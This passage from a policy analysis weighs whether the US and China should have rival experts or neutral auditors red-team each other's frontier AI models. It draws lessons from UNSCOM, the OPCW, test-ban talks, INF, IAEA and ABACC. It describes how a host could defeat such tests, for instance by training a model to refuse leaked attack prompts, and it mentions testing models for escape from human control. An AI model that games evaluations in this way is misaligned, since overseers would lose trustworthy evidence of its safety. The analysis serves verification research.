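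UNSCOM did know about, and had requested, a separate American operation to eavesdrop on the Iraqi security services that were hiding weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave UNSCOM the intercepts that bore on disarmament and kept the rest. The same services protected Saddam Hussein, and press reports said the information helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. American officials replied that Iraq was to blame for using the same people to guard both its weapons and its regime. Even on their account, in which nobody had abused the inspections, the United States learned things it could use in an attack on Iraq.

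According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, Saddam had obstructed UNSCOM partly because he feared this. By the time the press reports appeared, Iraq had stopped the inspections. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel then advised UNSCOM to use, wherever possible, UN employees as inspectors instead of experts on loan from governments. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the commission that Hans Blix later led.

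UNSCOM's *q* was 1 for anything that passed through the rigged relays, the same as if Iraq had invited American inspectors. An AI auditor could repeat the mistake by borrowing staff from an American agency or by installing an American company's testing software inside a Chinese laboratory. China would have to check the auditor's tools and contractors as well as its permanent staff.

### How Russian spies went after the OPCW

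A neutral auditor can also lose secrets even if all its staff are loyal. On 13 April 2018, the Dutch military intelligence service disrupted a Russian cyber operation against the OPCW in The Hague, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. Nine days earlier, Russia had lost the vote on a joint inquiry into the Salisbury poisoning.

The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* alleges that four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, came to The Hague on diplomatic passports. They parked a rental car beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment in the boot for breaking into its Wi-Fi. They allegedly planned to go next to a laboratory at Spiez in Switzerland, which was analysing chemical agents for the OPCW, including the one from Salisbury. No court has tested these charges, but the Dutch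 recovered the equipment, and data on it showed that somebody had used it in other countries.

The indictment also describes a similar operation that worked. In September 2016, two of the same officers allegedly broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel in Lausanne, Switzerland, during an anti-doping conference and used it to reach the laptop of a senior Canadian anti-doping official. Their colleagues then used the official's credentials to enter the network of the official's organisation in Canada. An AI auditor's staff would also stay in hotels, and their laptops might contain working attacks on several countries' models.

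Dutch intelligence, with British help, stopped the operation against the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW (2018) said that Dutch officials briefed its director-general about the operation on 4 October, almost six months later. A small auditor might have no such protection, and a host might dislike whoever provided it. If British and Dutch intelligence services guarded a neutral auditor's computers, China could reasonably wonder whether they were also using their access for other purposes.

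AI companies already have trouble controlling outsiders' access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. A group of unauthorised users soon got in, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. They guessed the model's location using information from an earlier leak at another company. They had not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had since revoked their access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC. If a group like this could get in, a determined intelligence agency probably could too.

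These cases are not enough to estimate *q*, because there is no count of the neutral inspections that leaked nothing, and successful spying often stays secret. But they suggest that a host should not assume a neutral's *q* is well below one sixth, especially if the neutral borrows its staff and tools or has weaker security than the company it visits.

### Would a rival's inspectors add much to existing leaks?

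Some analysts think hosts worry too much about a rival's inspectors, since the rival can steal most of the secrets anyway. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose "whole-lab inspection," in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies to check that both countries were keeping to an agreed slowdown. They could question staff, examine equipment, and read but not change internal messages, work logs, computer code and records of chip use.

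This is much broader than red-teaming, and Choussat and Khoja accept that it would make each country's companies transparent to the other. But they argue that this would change little. Employees move between companies, publish research and share breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign government could bribe or coerce staff, break into a company's network or plant spyware in its hardware. If one country raced ahead, its secrets would soon reach its rival. In the formula, they accept that a rival's *q* is 1 but argue that *V* is small.

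A month later, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models over millions of exchanges since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the agencies, the companies got around American restrictions by using middlemen known as "transfer stations", and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies also say that the companies tried to extract the models' written reasoning, and that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

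China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own efforts, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also called the charges groundless. But the ministry added that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials had defended distillation in much the same way at talks in Chengdu in July, and had said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. China therefore disputes that distillation is wrong more clearly than it denies that it happens.

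The advisory has at least one mistake. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the broad claim that Chinese developers already collect outputs from American models is well supported, regardless of what the government in Beijing knew. Chinese researchers have published papers on training with these outputs, and Reuters found many more examples in patents and company documents.

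Choussat and Khoja are probably right about the outputs of released models. Suppose Chinese companies can already get nine-tenths of what they would gain from a black-box test of a released American model. The test's *V* then falls from 10 to 1, so the United States would lose only 1 unit by letting a Chinese red team run it. A neutral auditor with white-box access, where *V* is still 60, would be safer only if its *q* were below one sixtieth. For released models, the rival's experts may well be the smaller risk, provided they have only black-box access.

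The accusations are much weaker evidence that China already has American companies' internal secrets, and may even be evidence against it. A company that had stolen an American model's weights would have less need to extract its abilities through millions of questions. Chinese intelligence might have stolen weights without sharing them, or the companies might lack the chips to run such a large model. Still, companies that can only buy a model's answers probably lack secrets they want. They also couldn't buy answers from unreleased models, for which a test between states would matter most.

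Whole-lab inspection would reveal little new only if existing leaks were very large. If full knowledge of a laboratory's internals is worth 60 units, spies would already need to have five-sixths of that value for inspectors to add only 10, the same loss as from a black-box test of an unreleased model. Inspectors could also understand what they saw better than a spy could, because they can ask a file's author which of its ideas worked, while a spy who gets the file may not know.

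*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists other things that monitors of AI computing might learn, such as how fast a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. A host also cannot be sure how much it is giving away, because future AI systems might draw conclusions from stored records that nobody can draw today. Monitoring computing power would reveal more of this than red-teaming would, but whole-lab inspectors would see the same records. Daley's argument builds on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020), which attributes this rarity to the difficulty of showing a rival enough to prove compliance without showing it enough to threaten one's security. Technical limits on what a test reveals could ease this problem. Dong, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, wants scientists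 from both countries to work out how to check models without exposing weights or trade secrets.

How much an inspector's knowledge would help China also depends on how China has been catching up. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations. If Washington is right, it should worry most about the outputs of unreleased American models, which even a black-box tester would see. If the others are right, Chinese developers can already make good use of new methods, so an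 inspector who learned American methods would do the US more harm than a tester who copied some answers.

American defences could raise *V* again. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to anyone they suspect of distillation. If this works, Chinese companies will get less through ordinary accounts, and a place on an official testing team will be worth more to them. A Chinese red team's thousands of strange prompts might also look like distillation. American companies would have to exempt the team from the altered answers, because otherwise it would be testing a different model from the one customers use.

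Under mutual inspection, each country would get something in return for the secrets it lost. If American and Chinese laboratories had equally valuable secrets, neither would fall behind the other by exchanging them, although both would lose ground to everyone else if the secrets spread further. But a country that thinks it is ahead expects to give away more than it gets. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day the advisory came out, according to ABC News. A government that believes this will expect to gain little from inspecting Chinese laboratories, many of which already publish their models' weights, and to lose a good deal by letting Chinese inspectors into its own.

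## Which testers have states been willing to admit?

A neutral auditor's main advantage over a rival's experts depends on the host granting it deeper access to the model. Neither country has yet given the other's testers access to its unreleased models, but states have been deciding since the 1950s whom to let into missile plants, chemical plants and nuclear sites.

### What inspection agreements usually provide

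The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms-control agreements. In April 2026 about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students spent two days working with the data, and two of the teams studied who inspects whom. They counted verification mechanisms, the provisions for checking that states comply. The database has 99 mechanisms from 1959 to 2015, and one treaty can contain several.

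In bilateral agreements, states nearly always inspect each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in these agreements work this way. In multilateral agreements, 53% do, while 26% rely on bodies created by the treaty and 21% on outside bodies.

| Type of agreement | Party-on-party | Institutional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 58 | 3 | 61 |
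| Multilateral | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| All | 78 | 21 | 99 |

Institutions have a larger role in challenge inspections, which a state demands when it suspects another of cheating. They carry out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the database, although only 21 of the 99 mechanisms are institutional. If each of the 13 belongs to a different mechanism, challenge inspections occur in 43% of the institutional mechanisms and about 5% of the party-on-party ones. An accused government may find it less humiliating to admit an institution's staff than its accuser's.

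Chennery and colleagues also find that inspectors from a rival state tend to get deep access to particular items, such as a missile, while institutions get access to broader areas. For AI, deep access to an item would mean white-box access to one named model, and access to an area would mean freedom to search a laboratory for undeclared models. If the United States and China followed the usual pattern, the rival would get the white-box access, whereas the case for a neutral auditor rests on the opposite assumption.

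Institutions also use remote monitoring equipment left on site, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of party-on-party inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight, in which governments inspect laboratories, and preparing for an international inspectorate later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an inspectorate for a treaty with many members, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to organise. For an agreement between only the United States and China, both teams' counts suggest that the two countries would inspect each other.

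These counts cannot show which kind of inspector a host would prefer. They cover only concluded agreements, so they omit any government that turned away every inspector. Two states may also inspect each other simply because setting up a permanent secretariat for two members is a lot of trouble. Many of the bilateral mechanisms probably come from a few treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which case 58 out of 61 reflects the practice of one pair of states more than that of states in general.

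The counts also describe what treaties allow, which can differ from what happens. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, but no member did so in its first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to use this right against a violator with a powerful patron. Chennery and colleagues say the 99 mechanisms come from 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues say 33. This discrepancy doesn't change the percentages, which are shares of mechanisms.

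### Rivals or neutrals at the control posts

Negotiators at the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests, which ran from October 1958 to January 1962, openly disagreed over whether to use rivals or neutrals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were the only nuclear powers when the talks began. Experts from eight countries had recommended detecting explosions from 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships, with some 30 specialists at each post. The Western plan put 19 of the posts in the Soviet Union and 16 on American territory, according to Time.

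*In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over who should verify a test ban. The Americans wanted verification by people who favoured neither side. The Soviet Union wanted reciprocal verification, in which each side checks the other and decides for itself whether the other is complying. It feared that an international system would be used as cover for spying, and it wanted to keep control of all operations on its own soil.

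In February 1959, according to The Press' *Deadlock at Geneva* (1959), the Soviet delegation proposed that citizens of the host country run each post of about 30 people, with only four or five supervisors from the three nuclear powers. The Soviet delegates asked how they could be sure that international staff would not discredit Russia with false reports or cover up American or British cheating. They said they would not trust such staff even at posts in India, Sweden or Mexico.

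The Western powers proposed that the staff of posts in countries without nuclear weapons be one-third American and British, one-third Soviet and one-third neutral. A British minister told Parliament that month that the Soviet proposals would exclude neutrals altogether (Hansard, 1959).

Moscow worried less about a few known adversaries, surrounded by Soviet staff, than about neutrals it could not vouch for. This is some evidence against the view that a host will trust a neutral's good faith more than a rival's. But Moscow also wanted as few foreigners of any kind as possible, and its plan would have given the Western supervisors little chance to look around.

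The Soviet Union then came to distrust neutrals as heads of the organisation too. When the talks resumed in 1961, it demanded that a "troika" run the organisation, with one Communist, one Western and one neutral member, each with a veto. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had fallen out with the UN's Swedish secretary-general over the Congo, and he told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. If a similar troika ran an AI inspectorate, China's representative could block a damning report about a Chinese model.

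The staffing dispute was one of several obstacles. The two sides also disagreed about how well seismographs could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and relations worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the conference adjourned for good in January 1962.

When talks continued in another forum, the United States, which had argued longest for impartial inspectors, moved towards the Soviet principle. In early 1963 it proposed that each nuclear side should choose which suspicious tremors on the other's territory to investigate, and should supply the leader and more than half of the technical staff of each inspection team, with international employees making up the rest. The host would fly the team in on its own aircraft, could send as many of its own people as there were inspectors,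 and would have to open no more than 500 square kilometres.

The Soviet Union refused to discuss these details until the West accepted its offer of two or three inspections a year. The United States had come down from 20 to seven but would go no lower. Any treaty also needed a two-thirds majority in the US Senate. Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, later wrote that President Kennedy thought a complete ban would have failed there.

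In August 1963 the three powers settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with no inspectors. Each could watch for such tests from outside the others' territory. Underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, stayed legal, and UNIDIR notes that the number of tests then rose.

The United States and China could make a similar bargain over AI. An agreement limited to released models would not require either country to admit any testers, because anyone can already attack those models. But it would not cover models that developers use only internally, and it might encourage developers to keep their most dangerous models in-house.

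Later treaties protected this kind of outside monitoring. The Alva Myrdal data contain ten clauses in which states promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of surveillance, and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral agreements. Under an equivalent agreement for AI, a host state would promise not to close the accounts of the rival's testers or send them altered answers. The testers might have to register their accounts so that companies could tell them from distillers, who use a model's answers to train their own models.

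### Thirty Americans beside a Soviet missile plant

By 1987 the Soviet Union was willing to admit far more. That year it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the United States, in which both gave up their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 1988 to 2001, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched every vehicle leaving it to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors, and later Russian ones, did the same at a plant in Utah.

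The American inspectors only had to determine, at the factory gate, whether a missile leaving the plant was an SS-20 or an SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. They had no right to enter the factory. The two missiles looked alike from outside because they had similar first stages, so the inspectors installed an X-ray machine to look inside the canisters. In 1990 the two sides disagreed about how to use it, and the plant sent out several missiles unscanned before the governments agreed on procedures.

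The United States also lost enthusiasm for inspection once it became a real prospect. Washington had demanded the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere at short notice. When Moscow began to accept such ideas in 1987, American intelligence agencies and defence companies realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, and Washington dropped the demand. The final treaty allowed inspections only at sites on an agreed list and at the two factory gates.

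The INF Treaty is the best evidence that states can tolerate a rival's experts in a sensitive place for years. But a tester who attacks an AI model has no single place to watch, as inspectors had at the Votkinsk gate, because the faults could be anywhere in the model's behaviour. A rival's access would be closer to that under INF if the agreement limited testing to one narrow question, such as whether a model can guide an amateur through making a particular pathogen, and let the tester examine the model as closely as that question required.

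The bargain was also reciprocal. Soviet officials who disliked having American inspectors at Votkinsk could take some comfort in having their own inspectors in Utah. Either side would have expected to lose its own post if it expelled the other's inspectors. A neutral party could not retaliate this way because it has no comparable site to close.

### Striking names off the list

A host that admits testers usually keeps some say over who they are. The INF Treaty required inspectors to be citizens of the country that sent them, but each side gave the other a list of names in advance, and the other could strike people off. Similarly, the IAEA's director general sends a state the name, nationality and qualifications of each proposed inspector, and under the standard agreement the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. A state can also withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals hinder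 inspections, the director general can complain to the agency's board.

A host can use this right to keep out a suspected spy, but also to get rid of the inspectors most likely to find something. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of its core group of experienced inspectors for Iran and had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment, the part of Iran's programme that most worried other governments. He called the withdrawal "disproportionate and unprecedented". Iran said it was within its rights and accused the United States, Britain, France and Germany of using the agency for political ends.

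Iran could weaken the IAEA by excluding only some of its inspectors. The agency could send others, but inspectors take years to learn a particular country's plants.

The same right could do even more damage to an AI red team, because so much depends on a few talented people, as the prize contests showed. Suppose a neutral auditor has a list of 12 testers, only three of whom would find a certain fault, and sends six chosen at random. The team has a 91% chance of including at least one of the three. If the host strikes one of the three from the list, the chance falls to 82%. If it strikes two, the chance falls to 60%, and if it strikes all three, the team will not find the fault.

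In the earlier example, the neutral had to find 75% of faults to match the American team. On these figures, it would still be the better choice after one well-aimed refusal, but not after two. China could also refuse the best American testers, but the United States could then do the same to Chinese testers, which gives both sides a reason to limit their refusals.

An agreement could limit the damage from refusals by capping their number, or by requiring the auditor's report to state how many there had been, so that Washington could trust the report less if there had been many. It could also require the host to object to testers before it builds the model, when it would not yet know which testers' skills to fear. That would work for a standing list of testers, though a host would probably insist on being able to remove someone who turned out to work for an intelligence agency.

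Some treaties exclude inspectors of certain nationalities in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from challenge inspection teams, although the accuser may ask to send an observer. In an AI inspection between the United States and China, the same rule would exclude both countries' citizens, who make up most of the people who have tested frontier models.

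### What competing AI companies nearly agreed

The closest AI has come so far to inspection by a rival is an exchange between two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, they tested each other's released models for signs of unsafe behaviour and published what they found. Each company used the other's application programming interface (API), the channel business customers use to send requests to a model, and relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its own models for the test.

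In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic considered a more formal arrangement, which The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed that September. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary by the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests for weaknesses and dangers in each other's models. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and both promised not to keep the other's data.

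OpenAI and Anthropic never concluded an agreement to test each other's AI. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relying on a podcast, reports that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the idea for unknown reasons. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, also describe a near-agreement, which would have covered public models.

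The terms protected secrets but weakened the test. A competitor with API access could find ways around a released model's safeguards, but any customer could do the same. The promise to keep no data would have been hard to check and hard to reconcile with good red-teaming, since a tester needs records to show that an attack worked and to retry it on the repaired model.

Ehsan suggests two reasons why a company might back away even if it believed in such tests. The tests would immediately show its best-equipped competitor its weaknesses, while everyone would share the safety benefits. They might also increase its legal liability. Elon Musk, who suggested a similar scheme, said a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. A written warning proves that the company knew of the danger, so a company that stays out avoids a risk that its competitors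 take on. Ehsan therefore thinks cross-testing would have to be compulsory to last. This is an investment writer's reasoning about companies, and nobody involved has confirmed that it explains what happened.

Governments have less to fear from lawsuits, but a warning on record would embarrass them in much the same way. If American testers had warned China about a fault in a Chinese model that later helped someone start an epidemic, China could not plausibly say that nobody had known. That prospect might make China more careful about releasing the model, or less willing to let the testers in.

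Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted a rival to black-box tests of released models, then agreed to give independent evaluators much deeper access, as with METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI. The case for a neutral auditor depends on hosts being willing to give neutrals more access than rivals.

This is an easier version of that bargain, though, because the companies and most of these evaluators are in the same country and under the same courts, and some of their staff know each other. China would have none of these reassurances with an auditor that Washington also had to trust.

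### What American and Chinese analysts propose

Some analysts doubt that either state will be able to inspect the other soon. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that a binding agreement "with real teeth" is probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own models safer for its own reasons and the two exchange ideas about how to do it. He thinks the most useful exchange might be about how to test for new dangers, such as a model's ability to design a pathogen or escape human control.

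Even this is risky, because working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to build it. Sheehan would accept a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, and would want even an adversary to adopt it. If the details are too sensitive to share, the two sides could discuss their general approach.

Under this plan the host tests its own models and does not need to admit foreigners. Sheehan accepts that American officials could not just take Chinese officials' word that they were testing for a danger. But he thinks talking with them would show whether they had thought seriously about it, which would help Washington predict what they might do. Such talks are useful for judging competence but give little protection against a capable developer that hides a fault it has found. A clean report from the host would also deserve less weight than one from either kind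 of outside tester.

Dong, the Tsinghua scholar who wants proof of safety without exposing trade secrets, comes closer to accepting outside testers. Dong complains that American companies and institutions now decide which models are dangerous and who may examine them, and that access follows "geopolitical camps" more than safety records. Beijing sees a system that serves the companies' interests, while Washington sees little value in a Chinese pledge that nobody can check. Dong proposes replicable tests run by third parties, so that verification can come before trust, as it did between the superpowers in the Cold War.

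The choice of tester would matter less if tests were replicable, because American, Chinese and Singaporean teams could all run the same test on the same model and get the same score. Replication works better for evaluations than for red-teaming, because repeating a red-team search that found nothing would miss the same faults.

Dong also wants verification to be continuous, independent and "jointly designed", and names researchers in Europe and Singapore as possible contributors alongside Chinese and American ones. Dong does not propose in the article that American officials come to China and attack its models. The article is one scholar's opinion, but it shows that a Chinese expert can publicly support third-party testing, at least when the tests apply to American companies too.

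*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, discusses how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. Its twelve authors include both Chinese and Western researchers. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treat the three as complementary. The names suggest that the choice between rival and neutral testers should matter most for oversight, which relies on human judgement. A mathematical proof or a secure chip depends less on who reads the result, provided both sides trust its designer.

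Shih and colleagues consider it an open question which arrangements China and the United States could both accept. They call for more research and testing, discussions with the authorities and industry, and development of verification that both sides can trust. Such work would have Chinese and American experts work together on tools before either country had to show the other a model.

### Would a host show a neutral more than a rival?

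Governments have often done the reverse of what the American companies did, admitting a rival's inspectors to check their most sensitive weapons while keeping neutral inspectors out. Under later treaties on long-range missiles, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles, with covers hiding the warheads' shape. Neither country let the IAEA do this. The United States and China both accept IAEA inspectors only at civilian nuclear sites they have chosen to offer.

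One reason is that a neutral inspector can be more dangerous than a rival who already has the knowledge at stake. Russia knows how to build a hydrogen bomb. Many IAEA inspectors come from countries that do not, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help those countries get one. Similarly, if AI testers had to see working instructions for a pathogen, the host might rather show them to American government scientists, who already know how such weapons work, than to a neutral auditor's staff. For training methods, the rival is the more dangerous tester, because it could learn methods it doesn't already have.

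Which state is ahead also affects what each will accept. Suppose white-box access to American models is worth 60 units to China, and access to Chinese models is worth 30 to the United States. If the two exchange white-box testers, the United States gives away 60 and receives 30. If a neutral with a 10% chance of leaking to either side tests both countries' models, the United States expects to give away 6 and receive 3. The country that is ahead should therefore prefer a neutral, and the country that is behind should prefer an exchange. The Geneva talks only partly fit this prediction. The Soviet Union had less advanced nuclear weapons and favoured reciprocal inspection, but it wanted very little inspection because secrecy was one of its main military advantages.

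China has admitted a rival's inspectors under economic pressure. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is an American regulator that inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, China refused to let it see the audit papers of Chinese companies, partly on grounds of state secrecy. A 2020 US law threatened to force about 200 Chinese companies off American stock exchanges. In August 2022 China agreed to the inspections, and that autumn more than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks examining papers in Hong Kong. In December the board announced that it had complete access for the first time.

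The case suggests that a penalty for refusing inspection can matter more than whether the inspector is neutral. However, audit papers are much less sensitive than an unreleased AI model, and China had billions of dollars in trading of its companies' shares at stake. If the United States barred untested Chinese models from its market, Chinese developers that wanted American customers might press Beijing to allow testing, but those with few American customers would have no reason to.

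A host state would quite plausibly give neutral auditors more access than a rival's experts if it regarded the model mainly as a commercial product, because it would then worry most about losing methods and weights to a competitor. But it would probably insist on approving the testers by name, which could remove the neutral auditors' advantage unless the agreement limited its right to refuse them.

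The record gives little reason to expect the same for a model that the host state's armed forces use. The host would more probably admit nobody, or exchange inspectors with its rival on one narrow question, as at Votkinsk. If the same model serves both customers and soldiers, the host's defence ministry is likely to make the final decision.

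## Can rivals and neutrals work in one team?

A host may refuse a team of only its rival's experts, and the rival may doubt a report written only by neutrals. The two governments could compromise by giving both sides, or both sides and a neutral, a role in the same test. They have three main designs to choose from.

- A joint agency. The two states set up one body, staff it with their own nationals and use it to send each country's testers to the other.
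- A neutral team with an observer. Neutral auditors attack the model while somebody from the rival state watches.
- Separate teams. The rival's experts and the neutrals test the same model apart from each other, then compare results.

| | Joint agency | Neutral team with observer | Separate teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | Agency staff from both states | The neutrals, with suggestions from the observer | Each team for itself |
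| Who touches the model | The rival's nationals, on the agency's behalf | Only the neutrals | Both teams, perhaps with different access |
| Who sees raw results | The testers and the agency, so in practice both states | The neutrals; the observer hears the findings | Each team sees its own until they compare |
| Who signs the report | The agency | The neutrals | Each team signs its own |

### How Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

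By the late 1980s, Brazil and Argentina could both enrich uranium outside international inspection, and each had some reason to fear that the other wanted a bomb. They began inspecting each other under a November 1990 declaration and created a joint agency, ABACC, in July 1991, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants, and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. ABACC says it uses this arrangement to keep the results impartial. The inspectors work for ABACC as well as their own governments. ABACC briefs them on the plant and lends them equipment and metal seals. The plant's operator accompanies them on site, and afterwards they write a report and enter their data in ABACC's database. ABACC also designates the inspectors and evaluates the inspections, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Each government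 appoints two of the four members of the commission above the agency's staff, and the two most senior officials, one from each country, swap posts every year.

The IAEA works alongside ABACC under an agreement of December 1991. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the two agencies carry out joint inspections, which ABACC's inspectors help coordinate. Each agency draws its own conclusions, which reassures other countries that Brazil and Argentina are not covering up for each other and means that a quarrel inside ABACC would not leave everybody without a report. The agencies share some tools, including software that ABACC developed for joint audits of nuclear accounts. Sharing saves money, but a mistake in the software could mislead both agencies.

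The arrangement has lasted 35 years. There have been more than 2,500 inspections, according to an article on latin-america.jp. ABACC (2026) reported in November that ten new Argentine inspectors had taken its training course.

Brazil and Argentina were already much friendlier in 1991 than the United States and China are now. The Brazilian and Argentine presidents had toured each other's once-secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. The inspectors also have a fairly definite job, checking that the nuclear material in a plant matches the records, so they have less to argue about than red-teamers would. Even so, Brazil keeps some things from inspectors. It put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to hide their design, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA for months about how much inspectors could see.

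A similar agency for AI would send American testers to attack Chinese models and Chinese testers to attack American ones. It could not safely plan the tests in as much detail as ABACC does. Both nationalities work at ABACC's headquarters, so somebody there could warn a plant what the inspectors would check. A warning does limited harm with uranium, because a plant cannot easily replace missing material. But a Chinese developer that got a list of planned attacks from a compatriot at the agency could train its model to refuse exactly those prompts. It would be better for the agency to approve a list of dangers, such as help with making pathogens, and let the visiting testers choose their attacks on the day.

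### The accuser's observer

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the suspicious state a much smaller part. A challenge inspection can cover any site on another member's territory, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The state that requests the inspection may propose an observer, either its own national or a third country's, to accompany the neutral inspectors. The inspected state should normally accept the observer but can refuse, and the final report must then record the refusal, according to the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

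*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the same site, gives the detailed rules. The observer may enter the site only as far as the inspected state allows. The inspectors must keep the observer informed about their work and findings. The observer can make recommendations, which the inspectors follow only as far as they see fit. The observer can also talk to the embassy at any time, over a line that the inspected state must provide. To protect its secrets, the inspected state can cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular listed chemicals are present. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it.

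The observer has no say in the report. The inspectors submit a preliminary version within three days of returning to base, and it goes to both states and to the OPCW's Executive Council. The inspected state later sees a draft of the final version and can ask the OPCW's staff to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The staff decide whether to agree, and keep the detailed evidence at headquarters. The observer may therefore be the only person from the accusing state who learns much about how the inspectors reached their findings.

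If neutral auditors tested a Chinese model, an American observer could note how long they worked, what kinds of attack they tried and whether they dropped a promising lead, all without seeing the model's weights. This would ease the fear that China had captured the auditors. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of capture, a clean report from a white-box neutral left a 10.7% chance of a fault. If an observer exposed half of all captured auditors, that chance would fall to 7.9%, the same as with an unwatched neutral that never misses a fault unless captured. This improvement assumes the observer is skilled enough to tell a real search from a staged one, and honest enough not to allege capture whenever the neutrals find nothing.

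Nobody knows how well the chemical weapons rules would work, because no state appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) notes that staff have to stay ready for one and report any problems to the Executive Council.

A current case shows how reluctant states are to request a challenge inspection. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that the council is examining allegations that Sudan's army used chemical weapons such as chlorine. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) reported that on 23 November the OPCW's head said some members had asked Sudan for explanations under the treaty and the organisation had offered technical help. The report did not mention a challenge inspection.

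A state that demands an inspection is publicly accusing another of cheating, which probably explains much of the reluctance to demand one. An AI agreement could remove the need for an accusation by requiring a test of every new frontier model, with an observer present each time.

### Agreeing on a method first

Before testing anything, American and Chinese testers might disagree about what counts as a proper test. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Successive American presidents held that existing methods could not show for certain whether a Soviet test had exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

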